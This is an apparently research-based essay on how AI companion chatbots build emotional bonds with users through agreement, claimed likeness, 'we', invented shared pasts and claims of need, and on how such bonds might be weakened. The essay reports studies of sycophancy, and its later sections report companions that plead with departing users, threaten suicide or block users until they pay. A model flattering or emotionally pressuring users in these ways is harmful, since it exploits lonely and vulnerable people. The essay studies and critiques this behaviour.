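A chatbot can strengthen a bond by agreeing with users, resembling them and talking as if the relationship mattered to it. In experiments, people felt closer to chatbots that did these things, or felt better understood by them, and in one trial they were sadder when the conversations ended. Most of the effects were small or moderate, and the warmest chatbot in that trial produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. None of the experiments measured whether anyone became fused with a chatbot. Most also changed a chatbot's whole manner at once, so they provide little evidence about the effect of any particular phrase.

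### Five kinds of wording

Fusion theory suggests which phrases to test. Self-verification, a shared essence and intense shared experience are the proposed causes of fusion, and a chatbot can put each into words. It can also say "we", which presents the chatbot and the user as a unit, or claim to need the user, which implies that the user makes the chatbot stronger. The table gives an invented example of each.

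| Kind of wording | What Otto might write to Ruth | Part of fusion it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming her self-view | "You always say you're stubborn, and you were stubborn about that rota." | Oneness, through self-verification |
| Claiming likeness | "I go over conversations in my head afterwards too." | Oneness, through a shared essence |
| Saying "we" | "We'll manage tomorrow." | Oneness |
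| Claiming a shared history | "I still think about the night your father was in hospital." | Oneness, through shared experience |
| Claiming to need her | "I'm a better listener because of you, and I need you." | Reciprocal strength, on Ruth's side |

Real messages often mix these. Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* includes a young woman whose parents did not support her going to a concert. Her companion promised to "create memories that belonged only to us while we were still young". The message combines a claim of likeness, the word "we" and a promise of shared history, so if it made her feel closer to the companion, we couldn't tell which of the three was responsible.

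### Confirming a self-view or flattering it

Self-verification and flattery are easy to confuse because they differ only when someone has a negative view of themselves.

| What Ruth thinks of herself | A reply that verifies it | A reply that flatters her |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm good in a crisis." | "You are. You stayed calm when the ward flooded." | The same reply |
| "I'm hard to live with." | "You can be. You didn't speak to your sister for a week." | "You're not hard to live with. You just have high standards." |

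Fusion theorists would expect the verifying reply in the second row to strengthen Ruth's bond with Otto more than the flattering one, even if she enjoyed the flattering one more.

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It gave a flattering reply, saying that backing away "isn't weakness" and that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She accepted this, trusted the companion more and asked for its judgment more often. Her account concerns trust and reliance, not fusion, but it suggests that flattery can also strengthen a relationship, so a user's growing loyalty doesn't show that the companion has verified anything.

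An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would ask companion users to name some of their own mildly negative traits, as the students did in 2009, and then have the chatbot either confirm or dispute them in an equally friendly tone. If fusion theory is right, confirmation should raise fusion scores more, even among people who preferred being contradicted. The researchers would have to exclude serious self-criticism, because a chatbot could harm a depressed person by agreeing with their worst opinion of themselves.

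### What the sycophancy experiments measured

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. It compared chatbots with high and low levels of sycophancy and reported the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. People saw very large differences in uncritical agreement (*d* = 2.17) and obsequiousness (1.85), and a smaller one in excitement (0.46). People were judging how the chatbots behaved, so these results don't measure a bond.

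Ibrahim and colleagues studied agreement in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their sycophantic chatbot affirmed people's views and reasoning, while a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. In some of the studies, a third chatbot challenged what people said. If Ruth complained about an argument with her sister, the sycophantic chatbot might tell her she was right to be annoyed. This resembles self-verification, but it would confirm her opinion of the argument rather than her view of herself.

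In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and for "esteem support" (*d* = 0.73), which means validation and recognition of their strengths. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.73 means that a random person from the sycophantic chatbot's group would give a higher rating than a random person from the neutral chatbot's group about 70% of the time. Ratings of the two chatbots' information and practical advice did not differ significantly.

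The three-week trial had 1,364 participants, including a group that used no chatbot. Each of the others talked to one type of chatbot throughout, every other day, about topics such as careers, habits and relationships. People felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral or challenging one. This feeling also grew faster than it did with the neutral chatbot, although neither kept memory of earlier conversations. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

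The sycophantic chatbot may not have worked by inflating people's opinions of themselves. In the trial, its users rated themselves against the average person about as favorably as the neutral group did (*d* = 0.06). The difference was slightly larger when they compared themselves with people they knew, but neither difference was statistically significant. So people can feel understood by an agreeable chatbot without coming to think much better of themselves.

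In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one to continue with. They were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Since feeling understood by a group increases fusion with it, feeling understood by a chatbot might be a first step towards fusion with it. But people can feel understood by a doctor after one appointment and never think of the doctor as part of themselves.

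Stanford (2026) reported a similar preference in a *Science* study. After talking to agreeable chatbots about conflicts with other people, users were more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred these chatbots. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which users also trusted a chatbot more when it fully affirmed their opinions. Trust and preference may lead to dependence because people return to a source they like, but they differ from dependence and differ even more from fusion.

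### Claiming to be like the user

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on similarity between people and chatbots, with 100 participants each. Participants chatted with two versions of a model, knowing that both were AI. They then rated six statements about each version from −2 to 2, including "I felt that we are similar" and "I felt that they understood me." The average rating, which the paper calls "affiliation", correlated at .89 with an existing scale of how connected people feel during a conversation, so it is best understood as a measure of closeness.

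In the first experiment, one version of GPT-4 wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. The 89 people in the final analysis felt closer to the calm version on average (*d* = 0.62). But the more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a rank correlation of .30), while anxiety was not significantly related to how close they felt to the calm one. This means that more anxious people were less put off by the anxious version than other people were, not that they preferred it.

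This is the closest any of the three experiments came to testing a negative self-view, because few people are proud of being anxious. But the chatbot presented *itself* as anxious and had no instructions to confirm that the participant was anxious. The result is therefore better evidence that a chatbot can strengthen the bond by claiming to be like the user than that it can do so through self-verification.

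Likeness between user and chatbot didn't help equally for every trait. The second experiment compared extroverted and introverted versions of the chatbot and analysed data from 97 people. More extroverted participants felt closer to the extroverted version (.28), but there was no sign that introverts felt closer than extroverts to the introverted one (.02).

In the third experiment, Castiello and colleagues measured each participant on five broad personality traits. They then had GPT-4.1 imitate that person's profile in one conversation and its exact opposite in the other. People felt closer to the version that matched them (*d* = 0.57), and 64% rated it above its opposite. The preference was stronger when the two profiles were further apart.

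This design makes it hard to separate similarity from pleasantness, because the opposite of a pleasant person is an unpleasant one. If Ruth is kind and fairly calm, her opposite would be unkind and nervous, and nearly anyone would rather talk to the version that resembles her. The matching chatbots did send more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and agreeable participants preferred their match most strongly, so some of the effect may come from pleasantness rather than similarity. The first experiment avoids this problem because the anxious version was the less pleasant one. Researchers could avoid it in the third by comparing a participant's own profile with that of a different but equally agreeable person.

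Companions also invent similarities to the user that a questionnaire wouldn't detect. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, said that when he talked about his family's lack of understanding, his companion told him that its own family had seemed to hate its autism. He felt that they could relate to each other and thought the $40 he paid was worth it. A user who believes such a story may feel that the companion shares something essential with them. But members of a support group can feel this about each other without becoming fused.

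### When the user becomes more like the model

The likeness can also come from a change in how users see themselves. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), 92 US adults rated themselves on 20 traits from 0 to 100%, talked to GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and rated themselves again. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object, and the others discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

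The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the trait questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. They then measured how far each person was from the model by adding up the gaps on all 20 traits:

*D* = |*s*₁ − *a*₁| + |*s*₂ − *a*₂| + … + |*s*₂₀ − *a*₂₀|

Here *s* is the person's rating and *a* is the model's. If Ruth rated herself 40% on one trait and the model's average was 70%, that trait would add 0.3 to the distance.

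Across both groups, people's self-ratings moved towards the model's (*d* = 0.51). Among those who discussed personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.19 to 3.83, or less than two percentage points for each of the 20 traits. In the impersonal group it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not statistically significant. Talking about personal matters therefore added only about one percentage point per trait. The *d* looks larger because it is relative to how much the shifts varied between people, rather than to the length of the scale.

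Still, this happened after a single short conversation, and 33 of the 46 people in the personal group said they hadn't noticed any change. People who talked longer tended to shift more, although those who got on well with the chatbot may have chosen to talk longer. Li and colleagues think such shifts could accumulate with regular use, but they did not follow up with participants.

This experiment measured self-concept, not closeness or fusion. Ruth might find it easier to feel one with Otto if she came to see herself as having the same traits. But someone whose self-image drifts towards whichever chatbot they use seems dependent, like Karim with Juno, rather than fused. Researchers would need to measure changes in both self-image and the bond in the same people to learn whether the drift accompanies fusion or dependence.

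### Turning the warmth up and down

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran the most thorough test of a chatbot's manner in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences, revealed things about itself and showed an interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

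They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behavior while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. The researchers added a second list to the first at one layer:

new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the vector's strength. Suppose two of the old numbers are 4 and 1, and the matching numbers in the vector are 2 and −1. With λ at 0.5, they become 5 and 0.5. With λ at −1, the vector is subtracted and they become 2 and 2. With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual.

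To find the vector, the researchers used thousands of pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same message, but only one was relationship-seeking. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the other kind more likely. The training did not change the model itself, Llama-3.1-70B.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. In a simulated test, a user asked the chatbot halfway through the conversation to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

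In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a model set to one of five strengths (λ), from −1 to 1. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. The table compares people with a relationship-seeking model (λ above 0) to people with a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

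| What participants rated from 0 to 100 | Difference in points | Nearest construct |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Attachment |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 | Closeness |
| Acting on its advice or wishing to consult it between sessions | +2.7 | Dependence |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | Self-disclosure |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Type of relationship |
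| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Wish for a companion |

Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a λ of 0.5 and was lower at 1, perhaps because people find strong emotion or talk of a past life unsettling in a machine. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of 0.28, more than half the strength that produced the most attachment.

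The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding models more engaging. People in every condition felt less understood over the month, and sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose, mostly in the last week. In the sycophancy trial, people felt more understood over time, perhaps because they all talked about their own lives rather than policy.

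About 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while coming to like the AI less. This pattern of wanting something more and enjoying it less is typical of dependence. An estimated one more person showed it for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

The trial also tested behavior by telling participants at the end that the servers would shut down, then letting them either finish immediately or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. 44% stayed to say goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking models, but it was also fairly high for the coldest model, so the warmer and colder models did not differ significantly on average. After saying goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% of people felt more negative about it, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other models. Staying meant giving up a few unpaid minutes,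 but good manners could explain that as well as attachment could.

Discussing personal matters instead of policy raised people's reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as relationship-seeking wording from the model did. Ruth's dependence on Otto might therefore come mainly from what she confides to it.

The steering changed many kinds of wording at once, so the trial can't show whether jokes, self-disclosure or invented experiences had the most effect. It also raised the model's sycophancy on a standard test from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used, so some of the attachment may have come from the model simply agreeing with users.

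OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran another four-week trial and got a different result. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* summarises the trial as finding that the randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use might cause dependence, or lonely people might use chatbots more. Either way, we shouldn't assume that every change in a chatbot's manner affects the bond.

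### "We" and a shared past

No one appears to have tested the word "we" by itself, though it would be easy. A chatbot could tell half its users "You got through a difficult week" and the other half "We got through a difficult week". Fusion theory would predict more oneness in the second group. But by saying "we", the chatbot also takes some of the credit. If Ruth had calmed an angry patient on her own, she might find "we did it" presumptuous, or feel a little less capable afterwards. The word could therefore raise oneness while lowering reciprocal strength.

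The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who asked people whether they and the chatbot had "shared the same thoughts and feelings about things". People whose self-ratings had moved further towards the model's agreed more strongly that they had, and enjoyed the conversation more. But these are correlations, and the experiment didn't vary how the chatbot referred to itself and the user together.

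Companions can make up past experiences. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photograph of where she was. It recommended a nearby restaurant and said it had once eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She found the restaurant, and although she knew the trip was made up, she no longer felt lonely.

Real memories had mostly no effect on attachment in the steering trial. For half the participants, the researchers gave the model summaries of earlier conversations and told it to use them. These participants noticed, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 in the group without summaries. They also saw the AI as slightly more like a friend (3 points).

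One reason may be that a warm chatbot seems to remember more than it does. Even without any summaries, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 13.2 points higher for memory than the relationship-avoiding ones. In the sycophancy trial, too, people felt increasingly understood by chatbots that forgot every conversation.

Shared history could still cause fusion with a companion. Four weeks of short chats would rarely include anything as intense as the ordeals that fusion researchers have studied. A better test would be to recruit people who had talked to a companion during a real crisis, then vary whether the companion later mentioned the crisis and whether it claimed to have gone through the crisis with them.

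### Claiming to need the user

A chatbot's claims that it needs the user are the most relevant to reciprocal strength, because they are about what the user does for the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions engage people's motivation to give care as well as to seek it. A companion can ask its user for help directly, which a celebrity can't do with an individual fan.

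One student told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, turning from his own problem to the chatbot's. This is good evidence that such a remark can prompt care, at least in one conversation. But people can care for something without feeling that they are one with it, as they do when they look after a stray dog.

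The woman whose companion kept asking whether she loved it described something closer to reciprocal strength. She told Chen and Hiniker that the companion might feel "alive" only when it was talking to her. Someone who believes her attention keeps a companion alive could well agree with the fusion item "I make Otto strong". Yet she also thought her companion was deeply insecure, and constant reassurance had not made it stronger.

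We can therefore distinguish pleading from giving credit. Pleading, such as "I'll fall apart without you," presents Otto as weak and makes Ruth responsible for it. Giving credit, such as "I explain things better since you started correcting me," presents Otto as stronger because of her. Fusion theory suggests that giving credit should increase reciprocal strength more, while pleading might mainly produce worry or guilt. The companions in the interviews mostly pleaded, and nobody seems to have compared the two in an experiment.

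Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied companions that plead with users who try to leave. For an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they took manipulative replies from real companion apps. Participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Some got a plain "Goodbye and take care." Others got a reply such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In other versions, the companion complained that the person was leaving too soon, demanded an answer, hinted at something they would miss or tried to restrain them.

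The researchers asked people how the reply had made them feel, including whether they felt curious or guilty and whether they enjoyed it. Someone may keep talking out of guilt, or to find out what the chatbot was hinting at, without feeling any closer to it. Staying longer after saying goodbye is therefore poor evidence of attachment and even poorer evidence of fusion.

Pleading can also drive people away. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to break up with a possessive companion, it threatened to kill itself, which left her afraid to try another relationship with an AI. Another woman kept her boyfriend, but because her companion seemed jealous of him, she started calling him "my boy best friend" when she talked to it.

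A third woman's companion blocked her whenever they argued. Winning it back used up her free messages, so she had to pay for more. Her payment, like a subscription, bought access to a relationship she enjoyed, but the quarrel and the message limit had made her need to pay.

Chen and Hiniker regard such behavior as a way for products to exploit people's impulse to look after relationships. The interviews can't show how much of it the companies intended. For instance, another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. The study also had no comparison group of users whose companions never pleaded, so it can't show whether pleading strengthened anyone's bond.

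A later test of loyalty could help answer that. If Otto's pleas only made Ruth feel guilty, she would probably help while it was asking and lose interest once it stopped. If they made her more fused with Otto, she should also be more willing to defend it when it hasn't asked for help.

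## Can the bond be weakened without harming the user?

The bond can probably be weakened without harming the user in some cases, but nobody has tested how. Research on fusion with groups suggests that people rarely lose a strong fusion quickly, and that they let go more easily when something else takes its place. Companies have changed or deleted AI companions within days, and many users have grieved. Studies of these users measured grief, complaints or attachment, not fusion, so we don't know whether anyone became less fused.

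### How long fusion lasts

In their original 2012 theory, Swann and colleagues called fusion "irrevocable". They reasoned that fusion draws on the personal self, which changes little, and that renouncing the target would come close to renouncing oneself. Someone who renounced a group after doing extreme things for it would also have to live with having done them for nothing.

They also had evidence, the correlations of .54 to .62 between strongly fused people's scores several months apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, about seven in ten people in the upper half the first time would be there again the second. That makes fusion fairly stable, but well short of irrevocable. Such a correlation also measures only how well people keep their places relative to one another. If everyone's fusion fell by two points, the correlation would be 1.

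Average levels of fusion do fall, as fusion with Spain did after the royal scandal and the secession attempts. People felt less warmly towards Spain as a whole, but no less warmly towards other Spaniards. Ruth might similarly read about a lawsuit and think less of AI companions in general without feeling any less close to Otto.

Passing feelings of fusion, or state fusion, seem easier to weaken than lasting trait fusion. In a 2019 experiment, people recalled an experience that had made them question their relationship with their group. This lowered their state fusion but not their trait fusion. A later study raised trait fusion by making people feel that their group saw them accurately, but didn't try to lower it. Swann and colleagues suspect that lowering it would be harder, and that most changes made in a laboratory wear off within weeks. If Ruth had just quarrelled with Otto, a low fusion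 score that evening would be a poor guide to her score a month later.

Fusion that starts with shared suffering may fade without intervention. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* compares six yearly surveys of Spaniards, with 22,826 participants in total. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with Spain rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, then fell to 2.43 in 2021 and 2.21 in 2022. Different people answered each year, so the surveys can't show that any individual changed. The year also explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. But in surveys in Ukraine, average fusion was also higher a month after the war began than a month before it, and lower again some months later, although the war was still going on.

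In an experiment in the same paper, reminding people of the pandemic raised their fusion with the country. This suggests that a companion could gently weaken a bond that began in a crisis by no longer bringing the crisis up. If Otto reminded Ruth every week of the night her father was in hospital, it might keep renewing a feeling that would otherwise fade.

### Reduction, removal and replacement

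Swann and colleagues propose three routes to defusion, the weakening or reversal of fusion. They call their proposals speculative, and most of their examples concern terrorists and gang members.

Reduction means damaging a person's ties to the target. Mosab Hassan Yousef, who fought for Hamas, became disillusioned when he saw that its leaders were responsible for hurting their own members. Other former terrorists describe betrayal or mistreatment as a reason for leaving. But criticism from outsiders can backfire. In a 2020 study, when people such as an imam or an Islamic State defector delivered messages against extremist groups, support for those groups increased among the people most at risk of radicalisation. In the 2019 experiment, however, participants supplied the doubts themselves. The two studies differed in other ways, so the source of the criticism may not explain the different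 results. If it does, Ruth's sister would do better to ask when Otto last let Ruth down than to call it a machine that flatters her.

Removal means separating the person from the target. Women who had been jihadists seemed to become less fused with Muslims and Islam in prison, while a study of men found no apparent effect, but both samples were extremely small. After the Tamil Tigers' defeat in Sri Lanka in 2009, former fighters who kept in touch with their comrades held more extreme views than those who didn't. Users who meet online to mourn their companions might likewise maintain the bond, though such a group may also be the only place where anyone takes their loss seriously.

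Replacement means finding another target for the fusion. Yousef joined a Christian Bible group, and other former terrorists started families. In Britain, the Twinning Project tries to get prisoners who are fused with gangs to fuse with a local football club instead. Swann and colleagues find this route the most attractive because the person still has something to rely on, but they admit that it is very difficult to persuade people to leave a world that defines them.

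The middle column below is inference, since nobody has tried these routes with people who are fused with a companion.

| Route | What it might mean for Ruth and Otto | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Ruth lists what has disappointed her about Otto, or Otto stops claiming to need her | She takes it as an attack on Otto |
| Removal | Shorter or less frequent conversations, or closing the service | She grieves and looks for a copy |
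| Replacement | Ruth builds up friendships or joins a choir before she cuts down | She has nobody to turn to, or just moves to another chatbot |

Swann and colleagues argue that even successful defusion would hurt, because strongly fused people rely on the target for support and for their sense of who they are. They therefore ask whether defusion is always necessary. If fused people act dangerously mainly when the target seems threatened, reducing the threat may be enough. A company could announce changes early, keep the old version running for a while and let users save their conversations. Ruth would still be as fused with Otto, but she would have less reason to do anything drastic.

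### Reminders that Otto is an AI

Jaime Banks, who studied people losing their companions when the Soulmate app closed in 2023, told Scientific American that these users knew their companions weren't real people. They said something like "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Bills introduced in New York and California in early 2025 proposed reminding users every few hours that a companion is not a real person, which assumes that users have forgotten.

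Fusion doesn't require any false belief, so correcting one is unlikely to weaken it. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI might do more for someone who is beginning to believe it is a trapped human being, but even then it may fail. If Gemini told Jonathan Gavalas it was an AI, as Google says, this did not prevent his death.

Some users may also take a reminder as outside criticism. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper about five online communities, reports that many users see the companion as separate from the company that runs it. They can then believe that the company has trapped, altered or censored the companion. If Ruth thought this way, a pop-up stating that Otto is only a program would seem to her like the company interrupting Otto.

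A message such as "You have been chatting for two hours" is less likely to provoke her, because it contains no judgment of Otto. It might help her get to bed, which would be useful if she were dependent, but it gives her no reason to feel less fused. Nobody appears to have tested whether either kind of reminder weakens fusion.

### Cooler wording and rerouting

A company can also make a companion less warm or less agreeable. In the four-week trial that varied a model's warmth, people with a colder model were less sad when each week's conversations ended. But they had never used a warmer version, so the trial suggests how to avoid creating a bond. It didn't test weakening an existing one, which would mean changing a companion the user already knows.

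Users often try to reverse such changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who responded to disruptive updates by giving the model new behavioral instructions or moving their companion to another platform. If Otto turned cold, Ruth might spend her evenings trying to restore it and become more preoccupied with it.

If the company rerouted Ruth's emotional conversations to another model, as OpenAI has done with some ChatGPT users, a different voice would answer just when she most wanted Otto. Rerouting could still be worth the distress if the other model were better at detecting that she was in danger.

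### Did the newer GPT models lose their empathy?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* has some evidence on this. It tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the same 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as panic attacks, loneliness and romantic attachment to an AI. Each conversation had ten turns and was run five times with each model. An automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

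| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In some conversations, the models differed much more than their averages suggest. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm began to describe their distress, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the AI, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's barely changed.

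A company may be able to make a chatbot safer in a crisis without making it less empathetic, although people often assume that safety requires a colder companion. But the evidence is weak, because the first author's company built the automated judge and no human experts checked its scores. The study also used the smallest GPT-5 model, with a neutral instruction to be supportive, so it didn't reproduce what ChatGPT users had lost.

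Despite this result, users may have noticed a real change, such as the loss of GPT-4o's humour or tone. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic and that users remembered its best moments. However, o4-mini's empathy varied even more, and users never became as devoted to that model. The researchers reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation, which is plausible but untested.

### When a companion changes overnight

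Sudden changes provide the best evidence of harm, although they aren't controlled experiments. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, active users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology. When Soulmate closed, dozens of users contacted Banks, and she described their grief as deep. They had a few days' notice, so they could at least say goodbye.

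*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), a *Harvard Gazette* article, describes a larger study. Julian De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates: Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023 and ChatGPT's switch to GPT-5 in 2025.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
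| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". Negative posts rose more steeply for Replika, which people use mainly for relationships, than for ChatGPT. Some of the extra negative posts about ChatGPT were presumably ordinary product complaints, but that is less likely for those that mentioned both loss and being depressed or unable to cope. The posts can't establish a diagnosis, and people who post on such forums probably use chatbots more than most users do.

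The study measured expressions of loss, which attachment could explain at least as well as fusion. Grief is also different from defusion, since a widow can mourn her husband for decades and still feel that he is part of her. Many of the Reddit users longed for their old companion, so the updates may have caused pain without weakening the bond.

How users interpret the change seems to matter. According to the summary of the MIT paper, people who think a loss is reversible may become stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats. A company that lets Ruth keep her conversations with Otto respects what they mean to her and makes the ending less brutal, but the same files could keep her hoping that Otto will return. A clear statement that the old version is not coming back might help, as long as it's true. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, then retired it six months later,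 which gave its users good reason to doubt any such statement.

### What China's rules forbid

Before China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out that the draft might cover only companions or nearly every chatbot. The final version applies to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, work assistants and study tools that don't do this. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not:

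- pander to users so much that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer
- manipulate users' emotions to get them to make unreasonable decisions that harm their interests
- design a service to replace real social contact
- offer virtual partners or relatives to minors
- keep a conversation going when a user asks to leave

Providers must also tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI, and show extra pop-ups to anyone with signs of excessive dependence. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Latham & Watkins lists a reminder every two hours among the measures for dependent users, but in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules (2026), this reminder applies to anyone who uses a service continuously.

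The rules target dependence, addiction and manipulation. They would prohibit a companion from begging Ruth to stay when she said goodnight, but she could still feel one with it. They allow adults to have virtual partners and even encourage companionship services for older people.

ByteDance and Alibaba nevertheless closed their customisable agents altogether. ByteDance attributed the closure of Doubao's agents to "product function adjustments", according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). An industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, thought the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which would matter little to either company, but regulators can also order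 a service to stop. The rules seem to have prompted the closures, but the companies chose to close everything.

### What followed for users

Doubao's users had until October 15 to save their conversations, while Qwen's users were to lose their agents' settings and past chats. Qwen planned to disable its human-like agents on July 10, five days before the new rules gave users the right to copy their chat history.

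Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that she cried for days and never got to say goodbye. She said the app ByteDance offered instead wasn't the same.

Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman who modelled an agent on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. They exchanged more than 35,000 messages, and her use became an addiction that made her cling to the past. She is the kind of user the rules were meant to protect, but she still wanted the relationship after the agent closed. She recreated her ex twice, first by moving her data to the other app and then by paying for a new version elsewhere. Neither felt right, and she said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

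Journalists chose these two people to interview, and other users may have felt relieved or hardly noticed. Nobody appears to have followed a broad group of users to see whether they slept more, saw more of their friends or became less dependent, so we can't tell whether the closures protected anyone.

### Protection or paternalism?

People who want to weaken these bonds argue that the comfort is misleading. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that people should treat a chatbot mainly as a tool that supports human relationships. A chatbot can sound caring, but it has nothing at stake, and its agreement can reinforce a user's delusions. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that psychological harm in the United States gave China a strong reason to tighten its rules.

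There is some evidence of distress among users who haven't lost their companion. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study of Replika users' Reddit posts. Users wrote increasingly about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The companion might have caused this, or people might have turned to it because their lives were getting worse. Many of the 18 users interviewed for the study had started during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup.

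Critics object that adults can judge this for themselves. "We're lonely, not stupid," a user named Kay says in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). Li Linlin compared losing her AI boyfriend to being separated from him by her parents. Some Chinese users suspect that the government wants women to have more children and sees virtual boyfriends as competition. The reports contain no evidence of this motive, but people who believe it will probably see any warning about their companion as an attack by an outsider.

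The bond may also do some good. De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, because it can provide security and make people more resilient. He worries that the company can then hurt them. Rose Guingrich, a Princeton psychologist, gave companions to people who had never used one and compared them with people who played word puzzles. In early results after three weeks, the companions had a neutral to fairly positive effect on social health. Three weeks with a new companion is very different from two years with one, but the result is evidence against treating every bond as harmful.

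Both sides would like users to have other people to turn to. A chatbot can suggest calling a friend, but this helps only if the user has one. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, used AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there. If a company had made her chatbot colder to send her back to her friends, it would have left her isolated.

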